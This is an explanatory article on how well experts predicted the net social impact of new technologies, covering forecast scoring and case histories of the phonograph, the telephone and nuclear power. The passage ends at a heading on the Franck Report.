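# How well experts have predicted the social impact of new generative technologies

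## What a forecast of net social impact is

A forecast of net social impact is a prediction about whether a new technology will leave society better or worse off. It covers all the benefits minus all the costs, compared with a world without the technology and weighted by some view of what matters. Inventors, scientists, officials and critics made predictions about the effects of the phonograph, the telephone, nuclear energy, genetic engineering and the internet, and are now making them about artificial intelligence. Enough time has passed to compare the early predictions about the older technologies with what happened, which researchers call retrospective technology assessment.

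The newest technologies on the list are generative. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind study, applies the word to AI systems that create new output instead of analysing existing data. The output may be text, images, sound, video or computer code. A deepfake, for example, is a synthetic image, recording or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Experts also forecast the social impact of the phonograph and the telephone, which are not generative in this sense, and most of those effects are now known.

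Many of these technologies are also dual-use, meaning they can serve beneficial and harmful ends with little or no change. A program that copies a voice from a short recording can narrate an audiobook, restore the voice of a patient who lost it to disease, or help a scammer call a grandmother in her grandson's voice. The same software does all three, so even a complete description of it would not be enough to predict which use will be most common.

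### Four predictions in one

Someone who predicts that voice cloning will be bad for society makes four predictions, though they may state only the last. The first is about what the technology will be able to do, for example fool a close relative using ten seconds of recorded speech. The second is about how people will use it, and how often. The third is about the effects of those uses, such as stolen savings, narrators out of work, and patients who can speak to their children again. The fourth is that the harms will outweigh the benefits.

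Each step depends on the one before it. A forecaster who misjudges the uses will add up the effects of things that hardly anybody does. Uncertainty also builds up. A forecaster who is 80% sure of the capability, 80% sure of the uses given that capability, and 80% sure of the effects given those uses should be only about 51% sure of the whole account (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), before considering whether the effects are good. A forecaster can also get the total right by luck. A critic who expected voice copying to do harm by ruining radio drama might be right about the harm but wrong about how it came about.

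Professional technology forecasting has mostly dealt with the early steps. *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, a chapter in a 2010 report from the US National Academies, defines the field as predicting the invention, timing, characteristics, performance or rate of spread of a useful machine, material or process. The definition does not mention who gains and who loses. The chapter also gives examples of forecasters who understood a device but missed what it was for. Xerox did pioneering work on the graphical interface, with the windows and icons that computers now have, but its managers never saw how it, combined with personal computing, could reshape their document business. AT&T was dominant early on but never controlled the market for mobile phones.

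The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the process from capability to use into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review on the legal site Jotwell gives an example in which a better language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and law firms' adoption of the tool is diffusion. The effects come with diffusion, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can deduce them from the technology alone, because they arise from how people and technology interact. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they point out that AI companions surprised most observers, while the manipulation of elections that many people had predicted had not happened when they wrote.

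Weidinger and colleagues make a similar division for safety testing, using misinformation as their example. Testing the model alone can show how often it produces false statements. Whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who is using the system, for what purpose, and whether the product clearly labels synthetic content. Whether they then damage public trust in the media depends on broader social conditions, such as how people share information and whether the society has fact-checking institutions. Their three layers (capability, human interaction and systemic impact) match the first three steps fairly well, but their framework concerns risks of harm and leaves out the benefits that a net forecast must also count.

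### Forecasts and warnings

A forecast is a statement about the future that is specific enough to check, ideally with a date and a probability. A warning is a statement, without a probability, that something harmful could happen, and the person who issues it often wants to prevent the harm.

In June 2020 Anthony Fauci, then the best-known infectious-disease official in the United States, warned that new Covid-19 cases could reach 100,000 a day if the country did not turn the outbreak around. A peak of 60,000 would not have shown Fauci to be wrong, because the warning was conditional and said only "could". Taken strictly, such a statement is almost impossible to refute. People reviewing past predictions can therefore make cautious people look foolish by treating every warning as a confident forecast, or never find anybody wrong because they excuse every failed forecast as "only a warning".

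The National Academies chapter argues that a forecast can succeed without being accurate, as long as people make better decisions with it than they would have made without it. By that standard, a false alarm that led a city to build a useful flood wall was a good forecast. The standard is reasonable for someone commissioning a forecast, but it is less useful to someone deciding how far to believe the next one, because that depends on accuracy.

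### Scoring a probability

The standard way to grade forecasts that carry probabilities is the Brier score. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) because forecasters could do better under existing grading schemes by "hedging", or announcing something other than what they believed. Each forecast's score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability given to each possible outcome and the result, counted as 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. These scores are averaged over all the forecasts, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible.

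Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and no rain 30%. If it rains, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)², or 0.18. If it stays dry, the score is (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)², or 0.98. A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.5 either way. One who gave rain a 100% chance on a dry day would score 2, the worst possible score.

Brier scored ten actual forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. The forecasts' average score was 0.19. A forecaster who knew only that it rains three times in ten, and so forecast 30% every time, would have scored 0.42. The difference between the two scores measures what the actual forecaster knew beyond the base rate, the ordinary frequency of the event. Many later writers score only the outcome in question and not its opposite. That halves every score, so the scale runs from 0 to 1 and always forecasting 50% gets 0.25.

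The scheme gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. On the halved scale, a person who believes the chance is p but announces f should expect a score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on f, and it is smallest, at zero, when f equals p. Somebody who is 70% sure expects a score of 0.21 if they say so and 0.30 if they claim certainty. Brier remarked that forecasters who put down only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, are fooling nobody but themselves. When the Weather Bureau tried the score on its rainfall forecasts, some early criticism came from staff who were disillusioned to find how seldom they could predict rain with much confidence.

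Calibration, a related but separate idea, is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of twenty events an 80% chance and sixteen happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If only eleven happen, the forecaster is overconfident. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. The unskilled forecaster who said 30% every time was perfectly calibrated, because it rained three times in ten, but the forecasts did not distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

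A well-calibrated expert can also seem unreliable if we examine only the developments that happened. Suppose an expert gave a 10% chance to each of a hundred possible developments, and ten of them took place. A historian who collects only those ten, because they are the ones people remember, will see that the expert thought each one unlikely and conclude that the expert was a bad forecaster. Histories of technology usually start from the surprises, but a fair evaluation starts from the predictions and checks how they turned out.

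Few early predictions about nuclear energy or the internet included a probability, so the Brier score is of little direct use for judging them. It is more useful for studies that score hundreds of forecasts with specific dates.

### Why the total is hard to score

Even if everyone stated probabilities, a forecast of net impact would be difficult to grade, and the history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) shows most of the difficulties. Industry valued these gases as coolants and spray propellants. In 1974, when their production was growing by 12% to 17% a year, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to restrict the gases, and the massive ozone losses that scientists had predicted did not occur.

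**Nobody can observe the world without the technology, or without the regulation.** To estimate what the Montreal Protocol had prevented, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting gases. In that simulation, 17% of the world's ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. These figures depend on the assumption that production would have grown by 3% a year, far below the real rate before 1974. In an earlier simulation that assumed roughly 7%, chlorine in the air reached a dangerous level about a decade sooner. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know how much CFC the world would have produced. Ozone is a favourable case because scientists can test the equations that describe its chemistry, whereas no comparable model exists for a twentieth century without the telephone.

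People weigh harms and benefits differently. An image generator might save ten million office workers an hour a week and also lead to fake nude pictures of ten thousand people. Two observers could agree on both numbers and still disagree about whether the world is better off, and further measurement wouldn't settle it. Weidinger and colleagues make the same point about safety testing, which they call "never neutral" because someone has to decide what to test, how to measure it and what result counts as good. A forecast of "net benefit" is incomplete unless the forecaster states the weights.

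The assessed impact of a technology depends on the year in which it is assessed. In 1973 an assessor would have considered CFCs a useful product with no known harm to the ozone layer. By 1985 an international scientific assessment had judged them a serious threat. The US government's atmospheric agency, NOAA (2026), reported in November that this year's Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. Its scientists said that unusual weather had enlarged the hole, and that it would have been larger still at the chemical levels of 2000. They expect the ozone layer to recover later this century, but someone who looked only at the size of the hole in 2026 might think the Montreal Protocol had failed. Forecasts also get worse as they look further ahead. The National Academies chapter notes that uncertainty generally grows with the time a forecast covers. It treats anything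 within five years as short-term, while the social effects of a major technology take decades.

A forecast is self-defeating if it turns out false because people acted on it, as when a warning prevents the disaster it describes. In some cases, no published forecast can be correct. Suppose a government will ban a product if experts put the chance of disaster at 50% or more, and a ban would cut that chance from 90% to 5%. Any published figure of 50% or more will be far too high, because it will trigger the ban, and any lower figure will be far too low, because it won't. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) formally defines this situation under its usual name, the prophet's dilemma.

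How often the dilemma arises in practice is open to dispute. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a post on the blog Unfolding Atlas, presents it as a general problem for forecasts of disaster. A reader rightly objected in the comments that a correct forecast exists whenever the response is gradual. For example, if the government adds precautions smoothly, so that the true chance of disaster equals 90% minus 0.8 times the chance the experts announce, the experts can announce 50% and be right. A correct forecast can be impossible only when the response jumps, as it does with a ban that is either on or off. Many responses to new technology jump in this way, but by no means all.

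Both the post and the 2025 paper recommend conditional forecasts, such as 90% if nobody acts and 5% if the government bans the product. Both forecasts can be true, and announcing them no longer makes them wrong. The post adds that some of the wide disagreement about the dangers of AI may come from people assuming different conditions without saying so, such as strict regulation or none. It borrows the term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how much a society will respond to a threat. Conditional forecasts are still hard to grade, because only one of the conditions comes about and the forecast for the other can't be checked.

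When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster can conveniently claim that the forecast defeated itself by prompting people to prevent it. The evidence supports this claim in the ozone case, because the treaty followed the 1974 warning and measurements show the levels of the chemicals falling. But if nobody acted on the warning and the disaster still didn't happen, the forecast was wrong.

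### A rule for grading old forecasts

The same questions apply to every technology, from the phonograph to the chatbot. What did people at the time predict about its uses, harms and benefits? What happened? Who was right? Different people may have been right about each part, since someone can foresee a use exactly and misjudge everything that follows from it.

An evaluation of past forecasts should include the predictions that came true as well as the famous blunders. A warning deserves credit if the harm occurred, or if the grader can name a step someone took that plausibly prevented it. Each verdict needs a date, because a later one may differ. A grader can declare a winner on net impact only if the result would hold after a reasonable change in how benefits and harms are weighted. Otherwise the grader should record the result as "undecided", even if the forecasters were very sure.

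## The phonograph and the telephone

Thomas Edison invented the phonograph, the first machine that could record sound and play it back, in 1877. Newspapers predicted so many uses for it that he set out his own list the following spring in *The Phonograph and its Future* (1878). He left the merely possible uses to the press and promised to cover only "the actual and the probable". He gave no probabilities, but he named about a dozen uses and said which mattered most, so both the list and the ranking can be checked against what happened.

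### What Edison expected

The 1878 machine had a thin plate that vibrated when someone spoke into the mouthpiece. A point attached to the plate dented a sheet of tinfoil moving beneath it. When the point passed over the dents again, they shook the plate and reproduced the speech. Edison's assistants could understand every word of newspaper columns recorded while they were out of the room. The voice lost some quality, which Edison considered "a non-essential in the practical application".

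Edison put letter-writing first on his list of uses for the phonograph. A businessman would speak into the machine and post the foil to his correspondent, who would play it on another phonograph, recognise the voice and file the sheet. Neither man would need a clerk, and the matter would stay private. Edison called letter-writing and other dictation the "main utility" of the phonograph and designed the standard machine around them. He also wanted courts to make witnesses speak into it, to create an unimpeachable record.

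After dictation, Edison listed books read aloud for blind people, hospital patients and anyone whose hands were busy, and then the teaching of elocution and spelling. Music came fifth. He was sure that people would use the phonograph for it "liberally", but his example was of a friend who sings during a morning call and a host who replays the song to guests that evening. Next was a family record of voices, including the last words of the dying. Then came products that depended on copying a recording many times, such as whole books on a single metal plate, musical boxes, toys, clocks, advertisements and the speeches of statesmen. Under musical boxes he came much closer to predicting the record industry, describing a cabinet that would reproduce the voice of the soprano Adelina Patti. The phonograph's sound was not yet good enough for this, though he expected it to be. Poor sound hardly mattered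 for a business letter but was the main obstacle to selling music, which probably helps to explain why he ranked dictation above music.

Edison discussed the telephone last. He thought its great weakness was that it left no record. He argued that if a phonograph recorded the call, two men in the same town would do better to negotiate by telephone from half a mile apart than in person. He also described a future telegraph company whose attendants would connect subscriber No. 923 in New York with subscriber No. 1001 in Boston for a private three-minute call. This was mostly an extrapolation, since a commercial telephone exchange had opened in New Haven, Connecticut, that January.

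Edison listed capturing sounds "with or without the knowledge or consent" of whoever made them among the things the phonograph could already do. He treated this as a selling point and did not discuss whom it might harm. In 1878 it was hardly a practical threat, because a speaker had to talk into the mouthpiece or speak loudly from two or three feet away. Secret recording became easy only after engineers developed microphones and amplifiers in the following century, and it has been a privacy problem ever since.

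Many histories reproduce Edison's forecast as a numbered list of ten uses, which is his own summary from ten years later. The list leaves out advertising, the direct connection of subscribers and recording without consent, and it doesn't show that he expected dictation to matter far more than music.

### "Now verified"

Edison spent much of the intervening decade on electric light. When he returned to the phonograph, he replaced the tinfoil with a wax cylinder and the clockwork with an electric motor. In *The Perfected Phonograph* (1888), he wrote that his predictions were "now verified" and that he was no longer predicting, only describing what the machine could do.

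Edison had only partly verified what the phonograph could do. In 1878 he had calculated that a ten-inch sheet could hold about 40,000 words, but the standard wax cylinder of 1888 held 800 to 1,000. He also said that he could fit *Nicholas Nickleby*, a novel of more than 300,000 words, on four larger cylinders, which would have meant some 80,000 words on each. He had no evidence yet of how people would use the machine, because it was only then going on sale.

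The new article gave more room to entertainment. Edison imagined somebody alone in a room ordering an assortment of songs, piano pieces, stories and anecdotes, and listening to them "at trifling expense". He also predicted recordings that would tell callers a telephone subscriber was out, messages left at an empty office, newspapers recorded on wax, and pay stations where people without a phonograph could hear a friend's recorded letter. He expected that hearing their own voices would make men brief, businesslike and straightforward.

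### What people did with it

Dictation disappointed its backers. The North American Phonograph Company, formed in 1888, leased machines to offices through local companies and went bankrupt in 1894. The machines needed careful adjustment, and offices already had stenographers. Office dictation survived as a business under names such as Dictaphone and Ediphone, so Edison was right that it would exist but overestimated its importance. *From Tin Foil to Stereo* (Read and Welch, 1976) recounts his efforts to make mailed "phonograms" a practical substitute for letters, alongside the far more successful sale of recorded music and comedy.

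The local companies found another source of income in saloons and arcades. In 1889 Louis Glass, who managed one of the companies in San Francisco, fitted a phonograph with listening tubes and a coin slot, and customers paid a nickel to hear a tune. Edison complained that such machines made the phonograph look like a toy, but they kept several local companies going and led to the jukebox. Edison's rivals then built the record industry around discs, which a factory could press in large numbers from a studio recording. Their machines only had to play, while Edison's standard phonograph also had to record because he expected its owners to write letters with it. Edison's firm left the phonograph business in 1929. Read and Welch report that the record industry was worth two billion dollars a year by the mid-1970s.

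Several of his other forecasts came true late. The Library of Congress began lending recorded books to blind readers in the 1930s, and answering machines became common in homes around the 1980s, about a century after he described one. The talking doll he promised for Christmas 1878 went on sale in 1890, and his company withdrew it within weeks. Anyone judging the forecasts in 1900 would have counted recorded books and answering machines as failures.

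### The musicians' warning

In 1906 John Philip Sousa, the best-known American bandleader, published a magazine article called "The Menace of Mechanical Music". He warned that families with a phonograph or a player piano would stop learning instruments, that amateur musicians would disappear, and that children who heard only machines would grow up singing like them. He also objected to manufacturers selling recordings of his marches without paying him.

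The financial complaint was about a harm already under way, and it led to a change in the law. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that a piano roll was not a copy of the sheet music under existing law, so its maker owed the composer nothing. In 1909 Congress gave composers two cents for each copy sold. Edison had expected recording to help authors instead, suggesting in 1888 that they could publish on cylinders to protect themselves from defective copyright laws.

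Sousa's cultural prediction is much harder to grade. American piano makers had one of their best years in 1909 and saw their sales collapse in the late 1920s, which fits his warning. But radio and the automobile also competed for people's evenings, and young musicians learned jazz and blues from recordings of players they could never have heard in person. Amateur music survived, though a smaller share of families may have made their own. Sousa did not emphasise job losses, but thousands of musicians lost work at the end of the 1920s, when films acquired recorded soundtracks and cinemas dismissed their orchestras.

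### Pool's study of the telephone

The evidence on phonograph predictions depends heavily on one man's forecast. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, gathered a much larger sample for the telephone in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983). Book and Frontani (2002) describe his method, which they borrowed for a study of early predictions about the web, in *Forecasting the Internet*. Pool collected 186 predictions spanning the 65 years from the telephone's invention in 1876 and compared them with what followed. The predictions covered when the telephone would become available, what people would use it for, the side effects of those uses, how it would interact with other technologies, and how it might help meet social goals.

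Pool sorted the predictions into four types:

- People will use the telephone in a certain way.
- People will use it in a certain way, and society will change as a result.
- Society will change once the telephone is in wide use, with no particular use named.
- Anything else.

Edison's dictation forecast would belong to the first type, and his claim that the phonograph would make men businesslike would belong to the third. The second type is the easiest to learn from, because a grader can tell whether the forecaster was wrong about the use or about its consequences.

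Pool found it hard to pin down why some of his forecasters did well and others badly. The clearest pattern was that the best forecasts considered the technology and the market together, which few forecasters did. As Book and Frontani report, most of the predictions had economic themes, yet Pool found little market analysis in them. Many people expected the telephone to affect business without working out who would pay for it.

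In an 1878 letter to investors in London, Alexander Graham Bell, the telephone's inventor, combined a technical forecast with a commercial one. He described wires running from homes, shops and factories to a central office that could connect any two of them, and later lines joining the central offices of different cities. A telephone on this network would be worth having because each new subscriber gave the others one more person to call. Bell also named the customers to approach first, among them bankers, merchants, police stations and hospitals, who could make the network pay for itself while it was still small.

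In 1891 a technical expert in the Bell System, the group of companies built on Bell's patents, declared that an automatic device relying on the subscriber's own actions could never connect calls satisfactorily. The statement appears in Purple Motes' *underestimating intelligence at network edges* (2010), a blog post on the expert's low opinion of telephone users. Also in 1891, the inventor Almon Strowger received a patent for an automatic exchange, and subscribers eventually learned to dial. The expert went wrong by considering only how hard the task looked at the time and ignoring how much a company would save if its customers did the operators' work.

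The more famous example is William Orton, president of the telegraph company Western Union, who refused to buy Bell's patents for $100,000 in late 1876. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* treats this as perhaps the worst decision in American business history. The story is weaker evidence about forecasting than it seems, because Orton left no detailed prediction to grade and Western Union had reversed course and was competing with Bell's company by 1878.

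The forecasts that the telephone would defeat crime have proved least accurate. They came from journalists and reformers, not from the people developing the telephone system or experts in law enforcement. This may suggest that insiders forecast better, but Bell and his associates also had the money and the patents to build what they predicted. Their forecasts could therefore look accurate in hindsight even if they had no special insight into what the public wanted. Book and Frontani cite a test in which high-school seniors predicted the success of technologies as well as industry experts and academics did.

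By the 1920s the telephone's success was making some observers overconfident. NCpedia's *Consequences of the Telephone* reproduces a text from the period that reported more than 17 million telephones in the United States and 70 million conversations a day in 1926, up from fewer than 8 million in 1900. The writer concluded that the expansion could "never be halted" as long as the business kept building. The Depression halted it, and the share of American households with a telephone fell from about 42% in 1929 to 31% in 1933.

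### Sociable calls

The telephone industry's largest error was failing to foresee that people would use the telephone for ordinary conversation. Claude Fischer, a sociologist at Berkeley, studied how Americans took up the telephone before 1940. In the WNYC Studios interview *Smooth Operator*, he explains that for about half a century companies printed notices in their directories telling subscribers to keep calls short and practical. Many of the managers had come from the telegraph business. In *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité*, Fischer (1990) argues that they saw the telephone as the telegraph's direct descendant and so assumed people would use it the same way.

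The advertisements match his account. *Why Social Media Is Like The Telephone Circa 1915* (Rourke, 2009) quotes several from Fischer's book *America Calling*. In 1909 the Bell System boasted that it "had to invent the business uses of the telephone". A 1910 advertisement recommended the telephone for making holiday arrangements but did not suggest calling people to wish them a happy holiday.

Subscribers chatted anyway. Smithsonian Magazine's *Texting Isn't the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills* describes a 1909 survey in which a manager classed 30% of calls as "idle gossip", averaging 7.5 minutes each. This was a single survey by a man who disliked such calls. Still, if the remaining calls averaged less than about 3.2 minutes, gossip took up more than half of talking time.

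Telephone managers saw subscribers chatting every day and classified it as misuse. They had some reason to, because a subscriber who paid a flat monthly rate and talked for an hour tied up a line and brought in no extra revenue. But they missed that the chance to chat would persuade more people to subscribe.

Telephone companies began to encourage social calls in the 1920s. In 1923 Southwestern Bell wanted its subscribers to think of the telephone "whenever they think of distant friends or relatives". Fischer told WNYC Studios that the change had two causes. Americans were buying cars, largely for pleasure, much faster than telephones, and new executives had arrived from marketing and journalism. One of them told colleagues that discouraging social calls was like a car maker telling customers not to drive on Sundays.

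Fischer's 1990 article credits consumers alone, which slightly overstates their role if new executives also mattered. The two accounts are compatible if subscribers began using the telephone for sociable calls and executives later decided to market that use. A *Book Review* of *America Calling* in the *Journal of Industrial Teacher Education* questions how Fischer sampled some of the voter and census records behind his statistics on who had telephones. This criticism has little bearing on the evidence about sociable calls, which comes mainly from directories, advertisements and company papers.

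Critics of the telephone foresaw better than the managers that people would use it to socialise, but they expected this to weaken social ties. Rourke also quotes a professor who complained that neighbours could now turn anyone's leisure into "a series of interruptions". Others worried about illicit courtship, and in 1926 a committee of the Knights of Columbus, a Catholic men's organisation, proposed discussing whether the telephone broke up home life and the old practice of visiting friends. Fischer concluded in *America Calling* that Americans mostly used the telephone to pursue the lives they already led more vigorously.

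### The ledger for each device

| | Foreseen | Missed or misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Phonograph: uses | Dictation, recorded books, music, answering and recording calls | Recorded music as the main business, coin machines |
| Phonograph: benefits | Books for blind people, voices and languages preserved | Musicians learning distant styles from records |
| Phonograph: costs | Unpaid composers, less music-making at home (Sousa) | Cinema musicians' jobs, the harm in secret recording |
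| Telephone: uses | Business calls, household orders, city and long-distance networks | Sociable calls (by the industry), dialling without an operator |
| Telephone: benefits | Time saved in business, quick calls for help | Company for people at home, and less effect on crime than reformers hoped |
| Telephone: costs | Interruptions, unsuitable courtships | Damage to visiting and home life, which critics overestimated |

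The telephone did more good than harm on almost any reasonable weighting, because the interruptions would have to count for a great deal to outweigh fast medical help, commerce and contact with relatives. It is safer to call the phonograph's net impact undecided. Most people would say that a century of recorded music far outweighs the harms, but someone who values making music more than hearing it could still agree with Sousa. Edison was confident that the phonograph would do good, and he may well have been right, but he expected most of the benefit to come from business letters.

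## Nuclear energy

Nuclear fission splits a heavy atom, such as uranium, and releases energy and neutrons that can split more atoms. Engineers keep this chain reaction steady in a reactor and use the heat to make electricity, while in a bomb it grows uncontrolled for about a millionth of a second. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it further for weapons, and a uranium-fuelled reactor turns some of its fuel into plutonium, which can be used in bombs. From 1945 on, scientists, officials and companies made predictions about both reactors and bombs, and unlike Edison they often gave figures and dates.

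### Electricity without a meter

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told an audience of science writers that their children would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter" in their homes. He also expected great famines to end and people to live much longer. Critics of nuclear power have quoted "too cheap to meter" ever since. The industry's defenders reply that Strauss meant fusion, the joining of light atoms, which the AEC was then studying in secret.

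Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), went through Strauss's papers while researching the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* and found no evidence that Strauss's prediction was about fusion. A few days after the speech, reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors). He repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion a very long-range prospect.

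So Strauss meant fission, and he was wrong, but he is a poor example of expert opinion. He told his audience that he was speaking for himself, not the AEC. The president of the power company Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the idea "a myth" because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. Even if uranium were free, customers would still have to pay for the power station, the wires and the staff.

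### Forecasts for the year 2000

Official forecasters sounded more sober than Strauss, and governments planned around their numbers. In 1975 Goodman and Krymm collected the main forecasts for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*. The table compares them with the capacity utilities had running in the target year. One gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of a large reactor.

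| Forecast | Made in | Target year | Forecast (GW) | Running (GW, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1962 | 1980 | 40 | 52 |
| United States | 1971 | 1980 | 151 | 52 |
| United States | 1974 | 1980 | 102 | 52 |
| World (IAEA, most likely) | 1974–75 | 1980 | 255 | 135 |
| United States (AEC range) | 1974 | 2000 | 850–1,400 | 97 |
| World (AEC range) | 1974 | 2000 | 2,450–3,950 | 350 |
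| World (IAEA, most likely) | 1974–75 | 2000 | 3,600 | 350 |

The IAEA's forecast of nuclear capacity in 2000 was about ten times too high, and even the bottom of the AEC's range for the world was seven times too high. In about 2008, world capacity was still only 371 GW, according to *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009). Forecasts made closer to the target year were not much better. The oldest of the eight dated American forecasts for 1980 that Goodman and Krymm list, from 1962, came nearest. The world forecast made five years ahead was almost twice the real figure. Yet a reactor took about eight years from contract to operation, so utilities must already have ordered nearly all those that could run by 1980.

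The forecasters reasoned mainly from the price of fuel. After the price of oil quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, they put the fuel for a nuclear kilowatt-hour at 0.4 cents, against 1.6 cents for oil. The savings would repay the extra cost of building a nuclear station within three or four years, which implied that a utility should build almost nothing else for its steady load. Goodman and Krymm named scarce finance, licensing and public attitudes as obstacles, and admitted that nobody could put numbers on several of these. They estimated 5,300 GW with every obstacle removed, then took off about a third to allow for all the obstacles together.

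The IAEA also overestimated growth in electricity demand. Electricity use had grown by 7% to 8% a year for decades, doubling about every ten years. The IAEA expected its forecast of 3,600 GW of nuclear capacity to be close to 40% of the world's generating capacity in 2000, which implies a total of about 9,000 GW. The actual total that year was roughly 3,400 GW, less than the forecast for nuclear power alone. At 40% of the actual total, nuclear capacity would have been about 1,400 GW, but its actual share was about 10%.

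That share fell short because plants took longer to build and cost far more than utilities had planned, and interest accumulated during construction. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* reports that by 1974 American utilities were running short of money, lenders were demanding stricter terms, and future demand growth was uncertain. Regulators tightened safety rules while plants were under construction, and opponents contested the plants in licensing hearings. The effect of each factor is hard to separate because every delay also increased interest costs.

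Accidents cannot have started the decline in the United States. The Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported that the government cut its low forecast of nuclear capacity in 2000 from 850 GW to 625 GW within a year, in 1975. By the time of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, utilities had placed the last orders that they would not later cancel. Accidents probably mattered more outside the United States. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) dates a dramatic worldwide slowdown to the period after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

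France is the best evidence that the economic reasoning was plausible. Goodman and Krymm expected nuclear stations to supply more than 80% of electricity by 2000 in countries that chose power sources on cost alone, and they named France and Japan as countries where this might happen. The French government backed a state-owned utility that built a few standard designs in series, and by 2000 reactors supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity, compared with about a third in Japan.

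### Digging with bombs

The AEC also expected to use nuclear explosions for construction. Under Project Plowshare, which began in 1957, it planned to blast out harbours and canals and to free natural gas trapped in rock. Three of the project's 27 tests released gas, but the gas was slightly radioactive and nobody would buy it. The programme ended in 1977 without a commercial product. Soviet engineers set off more than a hundred such explosions and used a few to put out fires at gas wells.

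In 1965, the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, a panel advising President Lyndon Johnson, said Plowshare might have long-term economic importance, but it worried more that an exemption for peaceful explosions would give countries a loophole for developing weapons. In 1974 India tested its first nuclear device and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The panel's warning about weapons was more accurate than the AEC's assessment of the technology's uses.

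### How often reactors melt

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a reactor accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of damage if the reactor lost its cooling and its containment building failed, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts on how likely this was and arrived at about one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact probability.

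The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the MIT professor Norman Rasmussen, used fault trees instead of a poll. The analysts listed the ways pumps, valves and operators could fail, assigned a rate to each failure, and combined the rates into a probability of an accident. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, they put the probability of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. According to an NRC history, outside reviewers in the late 1970s praised the method but criticized the "soothing tones" of the summary, which hid how uncertain the numbers were.

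Cores melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Rose and Sweeting (2016) counted past core melts and found one for every 3,704 years of reactor operation. *General Conclusions*, the last chapter of a book on nuclear accidents, gives a rate almost three times as high, based on 11 melts in 14,400 years of reactor operation. The rates probably differ because the two sources count separate melts differently, since three reactors melted at Fukushima alone.

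The 1975 estimate implies about 0.7 melts in 14,400 reactor-years. If it were right, the chance of four or more, the number implied by Rose and Sweeting's rate, would be about 0.6%. There is some reason to leave out Chernobyl, because Rasmussen's team studied two American reactors and Chernobyl was a Soviet design without a full containment building. Without Chernobyl, and with Fukushima counted as one accident, the chance of two or more melts is about 16%, which isn't low enough to reject the estimate. Fukushima's reactors, however, were of the same general type as one of the two American reactors.

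Later calculations match the accident record less well, because the industry claimed much lower accident frequencies. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, compared such figures with the record using Bayesian methods, which update a probability as evidence comes in. He concluded that the record rules them out under any reasonable assumption about how safety standards vary.

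### Deaths per unit of electricity

Nuclear accidents have been more frequent than official estimates implied, but less deadly than most people suppose. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares sources by deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour, which is about as much electricity as 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
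|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear rate is based on 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima. Estimates for Chernobyl that include cancers from tiny doses across Europe run into the thousands, some as high as 60,000. But even 60,000 deaths would raise the nuclear rate only to about 0.6, still well below the rate for gas.

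The fossil-fuel rates are probably too low. They are based on a 2007 study of European power stations, which have strict pollution controls, and Our World in Data's *Death rates per unit of electricity production* (2020) still used them in May 2026. Our World in Data calculates that the true world average for coal could be between 93 and 224 deaths per terawatt-hour.

Most of the Fukushima deaths came from the evacuation, which killed frail and elderly people, and not from radiation, which Brookhaven's scenario had concentrated on. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) put the damage from Fukushima at $166 billion and estimated a 50% chance of another event at least as costly every 60 to 150 years.

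### The Franck Report

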